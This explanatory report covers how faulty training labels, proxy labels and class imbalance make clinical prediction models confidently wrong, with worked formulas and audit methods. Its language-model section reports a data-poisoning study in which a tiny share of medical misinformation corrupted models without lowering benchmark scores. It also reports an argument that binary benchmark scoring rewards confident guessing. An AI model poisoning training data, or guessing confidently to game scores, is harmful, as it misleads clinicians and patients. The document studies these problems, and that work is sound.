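# How faults in training data make clinical models confidently wrong, and how to find them inside the model

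## What a clinical model learns and what its confidence means

A clinical prediction model is a computer program that takes information about a patient and returns a probability, for example that a lung nodule is cancer or that the patient will soon be readmitted to hospital. Developers collect records of past patients with known outcomes, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model until its output fits those outcomes. If the records contain wrong diagnoses, leave out groups of patients or include accidental cues, the model learns these faults too. It can then make confident errors, which are wrong predictions that it gives a high probability, for example above 0.9.

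### Three kinds of model

The simplest clinical models work on tables, with a row for each patient and a column for each feature, meaning any recorded input such as age or smoking history. The Mayo model, a risk score for lung nodules, has six features. Its developers used 629 patients whom the Mayo Clinic in the United States evaluated between 1984 and 1986, fitting the score to 419 of them and checking it on the other 210. It is an old model, but according to *Pulmonary nodules* clinicians still use it widely. *Advances in modelling the risk of benign and malignant lung nodules* gives the equation:

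x = −6.8272 + 0.0391 × age + 0.7917 × smoking + 1.3388 × previous cancer + 0.1274 × diameter in mm + 1.0407 × spiculation + 0.7838 × upper lobe

P = eˣ / (1 + eˣ)

Smoking, previous cancer, spiculation (a spiky outline) and position in the upper lobe count as 1 if present and 0 if absent. The multipliers are the model's weights. The sum x is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), and the second line turns it into a probability.

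For a 65-year-old smoker with no previous cancer and a smooth 15 mm nodule in the upper lobe, the sum is −0.80, which is a probability of 31%. If the nodule is spiculated, the sum rises by 1.04 and the probability becomes 56%. If the same patient has a previous cancer and a 25 mm nodule, spiculation again adds 1.04, but the probability rises only from 86% to 95%. A piece of evidence always adds the same amount to the log-odds, but its effect in percentage points depends on the patient's starting probability. Spiculation therefore multiplies the odds by e^1.0407, or about 2.8, for every patient. *Aggregation-Sensitive Mortality Associations and Firth Penalized Logistic Regression After Hip Fracture Surgery* uses the same form of model for deaths after an operation and converts its weights to odds ratios in the same way.

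The label is the outcome the model has to predict. In the Mayo data, a nodule counted as malignant if pathology confirmed cancer, and as benign if imaging over at least two years showed it was stable, shrinking or gone. The label is therefore the result of a procedure, and a very slow-growing cancer could in principle be labeled benign under the two-year rule. Features can be ambiguous too. *Bias in medical AI* (Cross, Choma and Onofrey, 2024) gives the example of an emergency-department model that uses old diagnosis codes. A missing code for heart failure may mean that the patient never had it or that another hospital holds the record, and the column looks identical in both cases.

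An image classifier works from brightness values rather than such columns. *From Classification to Clinical Trust* (Pagonis, Plomaritis and colleagues, 2026) describes a deep neural network trained to tell two brain tumours apart on magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). Glioma is infiltrative and malignant and needs urgent treatment, while doctors commonly manage meningioma less aggressively. The input is four scans of the same head, each resampled to 128 × 128 × 128 points, which gives about 8.4 million brightness values per patient. The network computes its own intermediate features from these values in many layers, and only the last step resembles the Mayo equation.

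Language models do something similar with text. *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) uses notes from MIMIC-III, an open collection of intensive-care records. It arranges each patient's notes in time order, generates questions and answers about later events, and trains an existing language model further on these pairs. For each question, the model is given only what the notes contained up to the moment of prediction. In *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) instead trained their Lang1 models from scratch, on 80 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from records at NYU Langone Health mixed with 627 billion from the internet. The largest of these models has 7 billion weights.

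### What training rewards

Training needs a measure of how badly the current weights fit the labels. For classification the usual choice is cross-entropy loss. For one patient with label y (1 if the record shows the condition, 0 if not) and predicted probability p, it is

loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. A probability of 0.99 on that label gives a loss of 0.01, 0.9 gives 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69 and 0.01 gives 4.6. The slope of the loss with respect to the log-odds is p − y, where p is the predicted probability of label 1 and y is the recorded label. For a patient with label 1, training therefore pushes the log-odds up in proportion to 1 − p, and the push weakens as p approaches 1 but never stops. The formula doesn't include the patient's true condition, so when a patient with cancer is recorded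 as healthy, training pushes the log-odds down exactly as hard as if the patient were healthy.

Cross-entropy pushes a model's predicted probability towards the frequency of the recorded label among patients the model cannot tell apart. Suppose 100 patients have identical features and 30 of them are labelled "malignant". If the model gives each of them a probability p of being malignant, the total loss is −30 ln p − 70 ln(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.30. The conflicting labels keep the prediction away from 0 and 1. A large network can tell almost all of its training patients apart, so little stops it from predicting close to 0 or 1 for each of them.

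Pagonis and colleagues tried to prevent this with label smoothing, which replaces the hard targets 0 and 1 with softer ones. They set its strength to 0.1, which in the usual two-class form of the method makes the target 0.95 for the recorded class. This smoothing penalises a probability of 0.999, but the probability that minimises the loss for a clear case is still above 0.9.

### Discrimination, calibration and confidence

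Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients with the condition above those without it. The standard measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC or AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition has a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. *Beyond AUC* gives the scale as 0.5 for no ability to discriminate to 1.0 for perfect ranking. The Mayo model reached 0.83 in the patients used to develop it and 0.80 in the validation group.

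Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, when a model is well calibrated, 30% of patients with a prediction of 30% go on to have the event (*Measuring the performance of prediction models to personalize treatment choice*).

A model can have either property without the other. Adding 2 to the Mayo intercept raises the first patient above from 31% to 77%. The ranking of patients stays the same, so the AUROC does not change, but every probability is now far too high. Conversely, 23% of the nodules in the Mayo cohort were malignant, so a model that gave every patient 23% would be perfectly calibrated for that cohort but have an AUROC of 0.5. *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores* criticizes studies of appendicitis models for relying on the AUROC, which does not measure whether a predicted probability is correct.

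Confidence is the probability that a model gives to the class it has chosen in a single prediction, while calibration describes groups of predictions. Much of the trouble with confident errors arises when people treat a calibration result for a group as an assurance about an individual patient.

### Fifteen confident errors in a well-calibrated model

The brain-tumour study by Pagonis and colleagues shows this. It used 2,251 patients from BraTS 2023, a public collection of brain-tumour scans, and held back 450 for the final test (250 with glioma and 200 with meningioma). The network classified 431 of the 450 correctly, about 96%, with an AUROC of 0.993 and an expected calibration error of 0.0165. To calculate that error, analysts sort predictions into bands of confidence, take the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each band, and average the gaps, giving more weight to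 bands with more predictions. Here the average gap was 1.65 percentage points.

Yet 15 of the 19 errors had a confidence above 0.9.

| Confidence | Predictions | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 435 | 420 | 15 | 3.4% |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 15 | 11 | 4 | 27% |
| Below 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

A model can be well calibrated and still make confident errors. In the top band, 420 of 435 predictions were right, or 96.6%. A model that gave each of those 435 patients a probability of 96.6% would be perfectly calibrated in that band and still be wrong about 15 times, and its calibration would not help identify which predictions were wrong.

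Pagonis and colleagues point out that 97% of all predictions lie above 0.9, so most errors have to fall there too. The figure of 15 errors out of 19 therefore doesn't show that the network grows surer when it is wrong. Confidence does carry information, since the error rate is about eight times higher below 0.9, but it is a poor safeguard. A hospital that sent every scan below 0.9 to a second reader would review 15 scans, catch 4 errors and miss 15. Pagonis and colleagues suggest an explicit "neither" output as future work, but with a cut-off of 0.9 it would miss the same 15 errors.

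The network also made the more dangerous error more often, classifying 16 gliomas as meningioma but only 3 meningiomas as glioma. Its meningioma predictions were wrong 7.5% of the time (16 of 213) and its glioma predictions 1.3% of the time (3 of 237), a difference that the overall calibration figure does not show.

Some of these cases were probably just hard. Two of the misclassified meningiomas looked like masses inside the brain tissue, and one glioma sat against the brain's outer border, where meningiomas usually grow. Clinicians who reviewed a selection of the errors found no such misleading features in others, although the review was small and they knew the true and predicted class. The network may also rely partly on differences between datasets. The glioma and meningioma scans in BraTS 2023 come from separate datasets, and healthy tissue well away from the tumour differs in average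 brightness between them, by more than one standard deviation on one of the four scan types. Pagonis and colleagues found that the constants used to standardise brightness predicted tumour type no better than chance on their own (AUROC 0.51), but they could not rule out other ways that dataset differences might reveal the tumour type. The test patients came from the same two datasets, so a network that relied partly on such a difference would still look accurate and well calibrated.

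### What physicians do with a wrong output

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians notice when an AI system's classification of patients is worthless. In two online experiments, with 105 and 118 physicians, each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, "Lyndsay syndrome". An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity, but the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and saw at once whether the patient recovered.

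In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. The physicians gave it to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. They later rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100, averaging 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct answer was 50 for both. Part of the reason may be that treating more of the "highly sensitive" patients raised their overall recovery rate, which made the wrong label look right. At those treatment rates, about 65% of them would recover, compared with 48% of the others. To see that the drug worked equally well in both groups, a physician had to compare the treated patients in one group with the treated patients in the other.

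That explanation does not apply to the second experiment, where the drug did nothing and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still gave it to 78% of one group and 37% of the other, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2, when the correct rating was zero. Vinas and colleagues attribute this to an illusion of causality, which arises easily when people treat often and recoveries are common anyway. In the first experiment, they also asked physicians about their attitudes to AI and how reliable they thought this system was. Neither predicted how often physicians gave the drug.

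The cases were hypothetical, and the physicians had no patient histories and no knowledge of the disease to weigh against the label. They also weren't told whether anyone had validated the system. Vinas and colleagues concede that deferring to it at the start was arguably sensible, but the final ratings, after 60 outcomes, are harder to defend. The experiments had no comparison group without the AI label, and an earlier study by the same team found the same pattern in members of the public when the classification was not presented as AI, so the effect may apply to labels in general. The system gave only categories, so the experiments cannot show whether a stated confidence of 95% persuades a doctor more than one of 60%. They do give reason to doubt that ordinary clinical feedback alone will expose a wrong output.

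### Where the errors start, and why the weights alone do not show it

Much of this report concerns five faults in training data. A label error is a recorded outcome that differs from the patient's true condition. A proxy label replaces the outcome of interest with a more convenient measure, such as using the cost of care to represent the need for it. Imbalance means that the data contain too few examples of some group or outcome. The model then tends towards "approximating mean trends" for those patients, as Cross and colleagues put it. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data for reasons other than the disease, as the source of a scan might in BraTS. Leakage means that the inputs include information that would not yet exist when a doctor needs the prediction, or would already reveal the outcome by then.

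Any of these five faults can leave the AUROC and the calibration error looking excellent if the test data share it. Tracing them takes internal weighting analysis, which is any examination of how much a model's output depends on each input or internal feature. For the Mayo model, this can start with the equation, but comparing the weights requires attention to their units. The weight for diameter is much smaller than the one for smoking, but it applies to each millimetre, so an increase from 5 to 25 mm adds 2.5 to the log-odds, compared with 0.8 for smoking.

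A deep network has no such list. Most of its weights connect intermediate values that have no clinical names. The size of a weight also doesn't measure its importance. Many networks, including the brain-tumour classifier, pass intermediate values through a function that keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. Multiplying the weights and added constant that produce one of these values by 10, and dividing the weights that leave it by 10, changes no predictions, but it makes the incoming weights a hundred times larger relative to the outgoing ones. Because the function sets negative numbers to zero, a weight can also matter for one patient and have no effect for the next.

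Analysts therefore measure effects. An attribution credits part of one prediction to one input, a probe tests what information the network's internal activations contain, and an ablation removes something to see how the output changes. These methods also need checking. Pagonis and colleagues made heat maps at four depths of their network, masked the 10% of points that each map marked as most important, and compared the fall in confidence with the fall from masking random points. Among the 420 patients whom the network had classified correctly with high confidence, masking the marked points had a larger effect at every depth. Among the remaining 30, who include all 15 confident errors, it had a slightly smaller effect than masking random points.

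## How wrong labels become confident predictions

Cross-entropy training pulls a model's output towards the frequency of the recorded label, so wrong labels shift its predictions. Randomly scattered errors make a well-fitted model less confident, but when errors concentrate in one kind of patient, the model can become nearly certain of the wrong answer for those patients.

### What a well-fitted model learns from faulty labels

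Take a large group of patients with identical features, and let p be the share who truly have the condition. The miss rate a is the share of patients with the condition whose label is negative. The false-positive rate b is the share of patients without the condition whose label is positive. Positive labels then come from two sources: correctly labelled patients with the condition, who make up p(1 − a) of the group, and wrongly labelled patients without it, who make up (1 − p)b. A model that fits the labels perfectly outputs the sum:

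q = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

*Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) derives this formula, and *Error-Bounded Correction of Noisy Labels* (2020) rearranges it as q = b + (1 − a − b)p. As p rises from 0 to 1, the output q rises in a straight line from b to 1 − a.

| True probability | Output if 10% of labels flip at random | Output if records miss 40% of cases | Output if records miss every case |
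|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.8% | 0.6% | 0% |
| 20% | 26% | 12% | 0% |
| 80% | 74% | 48% | 0% |
| 99% | 89% | 59% | 0% |

If 10% of labels are flipped at random, a perfectly fitted model predicts 89% for a patient whose true probability is 99%, and it never predicts above 90%. *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (2021) proves that, in general, random flips raise the average uncertainty of the predictions, which are then no longer calibrated to the true condition. Small risks change most in relative terms, since a true 1% becomes almost 11%. But the order of patients by predicted risk doesn't change, and each patient stays on the same side of 50%, so a classifier that reports only the more likely class gives the same answers.

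Missed cases are different because they push every prediction down. At a miss rate of 40%, a patient with a true probability of 80% gets a prediction of 48% and ends up in the wrong class.

The last column covers a subtype of a disease that doctors always record as something else. If the subtype has a recognisable appearance, the model learns to give patients with that appearance a near-zero probability of having the disease. More data from the same source would only make the model more confident. If the subtype looks much like correctly labelled cases, the model's prediction blends the labels of both groups, so the error is less extreme.

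### Missed diagnoses in one group

Suppose doctors miss 40% of cases in one group of patients and none elsewhere. Of 100 patients in that group with a true risk of 20%, 20 have the condition but only 12 have it in their records. The model predicts a risk of 12%, and it looks perfectly calibrated because a check against the records also finds 12 cases per 100. A hospital that treats everyone above 15% would treat none of the 100. In an additive risk score with a column for the group, the missing diagnoses would appear as a negative weight of about −0.6 on the log-odds scale, as if being in the group protected people from the disease.

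*Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (2026) simulated underdiagnosis of this kind. In three scenarios, the underserved group had 25% to 33% more true cases than an uncorrected model predicted, compared with 0% to 3% more in the reference group. In one of these scenarios, the AUROC for the underserved group was 0.71, the same as with perfect labels. If doctors miss the same share of cases at every level of risk, the ranking of patients within the group doesn't change, so the AUROC can't reveal the fault.

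The same pattern appears in real data on diabetes. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a model that predicts whether a doctor has diagnosed a person with diabetes from age, race or ethnicity, and body mass index. A diagnosis depends partly on how often a person sees a doctor. The model underestimated risk in every group, most of all for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, when judged against a label that also counts people whose blood test shows diabetes. Including race as an input didn't prevent this, because the model used race to predict who gets a diagnosis.

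Labels taken from clinical notes can have a similar fault. According to *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020), acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, can cause different symptoms in women, which can delay their care. A label that depends on certain phrases in the notes may therefore miss more women than men.

A model can treat a group differently only if its inputs reveal who belongs to it. If two groups of equal size both have a true risk of 20%, and doctors miss 40% of cases in one of them, a model that can't tell the groups apart predicts a 16% risk for everyone. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) tested this on medical images by relabelling 25% of the positive patients in one group as negative. For each combination of dataset and patient attribute, it compared ten networks trained on these labels with ten trained on the original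 ones. Where the images revealed little about group membership, the affected group lost little accuracy, because the network learned the correct pattern from the other patients. The more easily a network could tell the groups apart, the more accuracy the affected group lost. Deleting the column for sex or race is therefore not enough when the image reveals the same information.

Wrong labels in one group can also make predictions worse for another, though a model can look robust over a wide range of label noise before this happens. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) examines what happens when doctors test one group less often and untested patients count as negative. When only one group had wrong labels, a noise rate of 14.5% lowered the AUROC by no more than 0.003 in either group. At a noise rate of 68.3%, the AUROC fell from 0.990 to 0.900 in the group with wrong labels and from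 0.983 to 0.850 in the group with correct labels.

### Memorising individual wrong labels

The formula assumes that a model can't distinguish a mislabelled patient from correctly labelled patients with the same features. A large network usually can, so it can fit the common pattern and also learn one patient's wrong label. Its training prediction for that patient can then move away from 89%.

A toy calculation shows how the probability a network assigns to a wrong label keeps rising after training accuracy is perfect. Suppose the network can freely adjust one patient's log-odds for the recorded label, which is wrong. The log-odds start at 0, and each training step raises them by 1 − p, where p is now the probability of the recorded label. After the first step p is above 0.5, so the prediction already counts as correct in the training accuracy. After 100 steps p is about 0.99, and after 10,000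 steps it is about 0.9999.

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang et al., 2017) found that large networks could fit the training labels of standard image collections almost perfectly even when those labels were random. Such a network can do no better than chance on new images, because the labels it learned are unrelated to the images. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit et al., 2017) found that networks tend to learn simple patterns first and memorise the exceptions later, which is one reason to stop training early. Random label noise therefore lowers confidence only if training stops before the network has memorised much of it. After that, the network can be very confident in wrong answers for mislabelled training patients, and it may give the same wrong answers for new patients who closely resemble them.

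*Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) tries to correct the confidence figures directly by estimating the labels' error rates and using them to recover clean probabilities from the noisy ones. For two classes, the clean probability is p = (q − b)/(1 − a − b), where q is the model's output, a is the miss rate and b is the false-positive rate. With a miss rate of 40% and no false positives, an output of 12% becomes 20%. One way to estimate the rates is to use anchor points, which are cases that certainly belong to one class. If a well-fitted model outputs 60% for patients who definitely have the disease, the miss rate is 40%. The calculation needs predictions for patients outside the training set, because memorised predictions don't follow the formula. It also needs separate rates for any group whose records are worse.

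### When cost stands for need

A label can be recorded correctly and still be wrong for its purpose. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examines a commercial program that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The program predicted each patient's future health-care costs, and hospitals treated the prediction as a measure of need. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* quotes Obermeyer as saying that cost is appealing because many datasets include it and it needs no cleaning.

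The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. Patients at or above the 97th percentile of predicted cost qualified for the program automatically. At that percentile, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, published by one researcher's university, reports that the cost predictions were well calibrated in both groups. But Black patients received less care for the same level of illness, so they cost less.

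Black patients made up 17.7% of those the program selected automatically. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that the share would have been 46.5% without the bias. To get this figure, they replaced healthier patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients from below it until "the marginal patient was equally healthy" (NIHCM, *Research Insights*).

The researchers then worked with the manufacturer on a new label that combined predicted cost with the predicted number of active chronic conditions. They measured bias as how many more chronic conditions Black patients had than white patients with the same score. Chicago Booth reports that the new label reduced this bias by 86%. The program used the same kind of records as before, and most of the gain came from changing what it was trained to predict.

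*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the original findings concern one algorithm at one academic medical centre. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients, so it is unlikely to be specific to that centre. Other programs that predict cost could still behave differently, depending on their inputs and on how unequal access to care is where they are used.

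Extra inputs can make a proxy label more harmful. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) compares two models trained to predict future cost from the data that Obermeyer's team released. One used 150 inputs, including demographics and past spending, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. At every program size, the smaller model found more patients who had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. It also selected more Black patients. The released data are synthetic but were built to resemble the original data.

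Past spending predicts future spending well, but when two patients are equally ill, the difference in their past spending partly reflects access to care. A model trained on cost still gives past spending a large weight, which makes it an overweighted feature, meaning one whose effect is larger than the clinical evidence supports. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues consider predictions that are linear in an extra input. They prove that developers should leave that input out if, with the other inputs held fixed, it is correlated positively with the proxy and negatively with the true outcome, or the reverse. Checking this requires some knowledge of the true outcome, which developers using a proxy usually lack. If the proxy differs from the true outcome only by independent random noise, the problem disappears and more inputs generally help.

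### Labels that software writes

Large image collections often get their labels from software that reads radiologists' reports. *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (2022) cites a comparison of such labels with radiologists' own annotations for CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays. The F1 score was as low as 0.76 for "no finding". F1 combines precision (the share of assigned labels that are right) with recall (the share of true cases that get the label). If the two were equal, about a quarter of the "no finding" labels would be wrong. These mistakes are probably systematic, because software that misreads a phrase will misread it every time. If a hospital or radiologist habitually uses that phrase, many of their patients will get the same wrong label.

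Classifiers can also produce labels for training other classifiers. Zhaksylyk, Imasheva and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised vs. adversarially pre-trained pseudo-label generators for semi-supervised breast cancer patch classification*, trained a network on labelled pieces of tissue images and applied it to 347,884 unlabelled ones. They kept only predictions of at least 0.85 or at most 0.15, turned these into labels of 1 and 0, and trained a new network on them together with the original labels. The cut-off removes doubtful cases but keeps every confident error. Even if the first network were perfectly calibrated, 15% of the pieces with a prediction of exactly 0.85 would get the wrong label, and the new network would be trained on the label 1 without the original 0.85.

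### Language models: false text and rewarded guesses

A language model learns to predict each next token, so the training text serves as the label. If that text contains a false medical claim, training raises the probability that the model will repeat it. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber et al., 2025) found that replacing 0.001% of training tokens with medical misinformation was enough to make the resulting models more likely to repeat medical errors. These models still scored as well as clean ones on benchmarks commonly used for medical language models. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* also found little change in benchmark scores after further training on false medical examples. A good benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that the training text was sound.

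Correct text doesn't prevent false answers either. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They argue that producing a correct answer is at least as hard as recognising one. Their argument uses the model's own probabilities to sort true statements from false ones in a test where half are true and half are random errors. If the model gets a share e of them wrong, its rate of false answers is at least about 2e, provided that it is roughly calibrated and there are many more possible wrong answers than right ones.

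Facts that follow no pattern are the clearest case. A model can't infer a person's birthday from their name, so it can know the birthday only if it has seen it in training. The share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training text estimates the share that never appear. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a model that has completed only this first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Much of medicine does follow patterns, so this bound doesn't apply to diagnosis in general, but it could apply to details such as the figures in a little-cited case report.

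Kalai and colleagues also argue that benchmark scoring contributes to false answers. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". When a model is 30% sure of an answer, guessing earns an expected 0.3 points and abstaining earns none, so developers who tune for these scores reward guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. They propose stating a required confidence t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, and the same guess would lose 6 points on average. They support their claim about scoring with an argument from incentives and a survey of benchmarks, but no experiment showing that new scoring rules reduce false answers.

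A model may state such a guess confidently while assigning it a low probability. If it spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates, each gets less than 0.3%, but the answer still names a single date without any hint of doubt. The probabilities may still be useful to an auditor. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice questions and can assess their own answers. It also describes two other explanations for false answers. One is a proof that no language model can be correct on all inputs, and the other is the tendency of human raters to reward answers that agree with them. Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that hallucination is inevitable, because a system could answer a fixed list of questions and otherwise reply "I don't know".

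### Auditing the labels

An audit of the labels starts with predictions for patients the model has not trained on. The auditor splits the patients into, say, five parts, trains the model on four and predicts the labels in the fifth, and repeats this until every record has a held-out prediction. All records of one patient must stay in the same part, or the model may repeat a label it memorised from that patient's other records.

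The next step is to rank the records by how strongly the prediction contradicts the label. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2021) developed a widely used method for this in *Confident Learning*. For each class, the method averages the probability that the model gives to that class across the records labelled with it, and uses this average as a threshold. If records labelled "malignant" have an average malignant probability of 0.8, then a record labelled "benign" with a malignant probability of 0.85 is a suspected error. Separate thresholds allow for a model that is generally more confident about one class than another. Counting the suspected errors in each direction also gives a first estimate of a and b. The method depends on the quality of the model. *Unbiased Loss Functions for Multilabel Classification with Missing Labels* (2021) states that a sufficiently accurate model of the true probabilities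 can identify mislabelled samples if the errors don't depend on the patients' features.

A record flagged by the ranking may also be correctly labelled but come from an unusual patient, so people have to check it. Several readers should examine each flagged record independently, without seeing its label or the model's prediction. In experiments by Vinas and colleagues, physicians kept trusting a worthless classification, which is a good reason to hide both. The readers should also examine a random sample of unflagged records from each patient group, because otherwise the audit can find errors but can't estimate how common they are.

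Suppose a group has 1,000 patients, 100 with a positive label and 900 with a negative one. The readers confirm 95 of the positives. They also re-read 200 random negatives and find the disease in 10, or 5%, which suggests about 45 missed cases among the 900. The miss rate is then 45 of the 140 patients with the disease, or 32%, although 95% of the negative labels are correct. Because the sample is small, the uncertainty in the 5% alone puts the miss rate anywhere between about 19% and 46%. Comparing groups reliably may take many more readings.

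Automated tools can't yet replace the reading. *KAISEN* (2026) tests a procedure for deciding whether a difference between patient groups comes from the model or from noisy labels. In 48 simulated runs where both causes were present, the procedure attributed the difference to the model in 21 and to the labels in 27, so it missed one real cause every time. In another 48 runs, all with a fault in the model, it found no material difference in 36 and attributed the difference to the labels in the other 12.

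### Errors that every label shares

The ranking works because most labels are right and the wrong ones stand out. When a subtype is always mislabeled, the held-out prediction repeats the error and agrees with the label, so the record goes to the bottom of the list. If one careful doctor does diagnose the subtype correctly, that record rises to the top as a suspected mistake.

A partial error can mislead the audit in the same way. In the group with a true risk of 20% and a miss rate of 40%, the model predicts a 12% risk for all 100 patients. The 8 patients whose disease the records miss are labelled negative, so each has a loss of only 0.13. The 12 patients whose disease was recorded each have a loss of 2.1. Ranking by loss therefore puts these 12 correct labels at the top of the list of suspected errors, and an automatic clean-up that deleted or reversed them would lower the predicted risk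 further.

Re-reading helps only if the readers have better evidence than the people who made the labels. Cross and colleagues recommend expert consensus as a protection against individual bias, but readers with the same training and scan may all overlook the same thing. An audit also misses the problem with a proxy label, such as cost used in place of illness, because the recorded costs are accurate. Finding these errors requires a separate measurement of the condition, such as blood tests for people without a diabetes diagnosis or the count of chronic illnesses that Obermeyer's study compared with predicted costs.

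## How imbalanced data distort predicted risk

Even when every label is right, a model's predictions depend on how many patients of each kind are in the training data. An outcome is rare when few patients have it, such as a complication that affects 1% of them. Developers often treat a rare outcome as a fault and correct for it, but the correction can itself produce confident errors. A separate problem arises when a group is under-represented, meaning that the data contain few of its members, whatever their outcomes. Overall performance figures tend to hide this problem.

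### Why a rare outcome is not a bias

Predicted probabilities should be low when an outcome is rare. If 1% of patients have the event, the average prediction should be 1%. In *Bias and Class Imbalance in Oncologic Data*, Tasci, Zhuge and colleagues (2022) instead express the common view that developers should counteract imbalance because it pulls predicted probabilities towards the majority class.

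Standard logistic regression gets this average right on its training data. At the lowest total loss, the slopes p − y add up to zero across all patients, so the predicted probabilities add up to the number of recorded events. If 100 of 10,000 patients had the event, the predictions sum to 100. The same holds within the group marked by any yes/no feature, so the predictions for smokers add up to the number of events among smokers. If the true log-odds are a weighted sum of the features, the fitted weights also approach their true values as the data grow, however rare the outcome.

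Accuracy, the share of patients a model classifies correctly, is misleading when few patients have the event. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues point out in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (2022) that if 1% of patients have the event, a model that calls everyone low risk is 99% accurate. In their simulations of a 1% outcome, ordinary logistic models did much the same at a cut-off of 50%, because the predicted risks were sound and hardly anyone's reached 50%. The median sensitivity (the share of patients with the event whom the model flags) was 0%, and the median specificity (the share of patients without the event whom the model doesn't flag) was 100%.

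The main problem is the small number of events. A dataset of 2,500 patients with a 1% outcome has about 25 events, which is very few for a model with 24 features. Some combination of features may then perfectly separate the patients who had the event from those who didn't. If so, training can keep lowering the loss by making the weights larger, which pushes predictions towards 0 and 1 based on only 25 events. Collecting more events, using fewer features or penalising large weights reduces this risk.

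### How balancing the classes inflates risk

The usual remedy for imbalance is resampling, which changes the training data until both outcomes are equally common. Random undersampling discards patients without the event, and random oversampling copies patients with it. SMOTE, the synthetic minority oversampling technique, creates artificial patients whose values lie at a random point between those of a patient with the event and those of one of the most similar patients who also had it.

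Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients have the event. Oversampling copies their records until they number 9,900, the same as the patients without it. Each event now counts 99 times, so among patients with identical features, the ratio of events to non-events is 99 times too high. A patient with a true risk of 5% has odds of 5/95, or 0.053. The model learns odds of 5.2, or a probability of 84%.

| True risk | Prediction after balancing a 1% outcome |
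|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 5% | 84% |
| 10% | 92% |

When a model's predicted odds are 99 times the true odds, every patient with a true risk above 8.3%, or one in twelve, gets a prediction above 90%. Undersampling inflates the odds this much if it keeps only one in 99 of the patients without the event. Another common remedy is to weight the loss, which Tasci and colleagues describe as multiplying the loss for patients with the event by a factor α. For patients with a true risk p, the weighted loss is lowest when the predicted odds are α × p/(1 − p), so α = 99 inflates predicted risk just as much.

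A constant on the log-odds scale reverses the inflation. If π is the true share of patients with the event and s is their share after resampling, then

corrected log-odds = model log-odds − ln[s(1 − π) / ((1 − s)π)]

For π = 0.01 and s = 0.5, the constant is ln 99, or 4.60. The inflated risk of 84% has log-odds of 1.65, and subtracting 4.60 gives −2.94, which converts back to 5%. The AUROC stays the same, as it does when the Mayo intercept changes. The correction requires the value of π where the model will be used, and π can differ between hospitals.

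### What happens in simulated and real data

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues tested the three resampling methods in 24 simulated scenarios. They varied the size of the training set (2,500 or 5,000), the number of features (3 to 24) and the share of patients with the event (1%, 10% or 30%). Each scenario had 2,000 runs and a test set of 100,000 simulated patients. In the 1% scenarios, resampling never raised the median AUROC.

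Calibration was far worse after resampling. The main measure was the calibration intercept, the constant added to a model's log-odds to make its average prediction correct. A perfect model has an intercept of 0, and a negative intercept means the predictions are too high. Without resampling, the median intercepts lay between −0.05 and 0.03. After resampling, they were −4.5 or lower for a 1% outcome and −2.1 or lower for a 10% outcome. The formula gives −4.60 and −2.20, respectively.

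The same study applied the methods to 3,369 premenopausal women with a tumour in or near an ovary, 20% of whom had a malignant one. The AUROC was 0.79 to 0.80 for every version of the model. At a cut-off of 50%, the model without resampling found only 31% of the malignant tumours, with a specificity of 96%. Resampling raised the sensitivity to around 70%, and so did keeping the model without resampling and lowering its cut-off to 19.2%, the share of malignant tumours in the training data. Either way, the specificity fell to between 74% and 78%.

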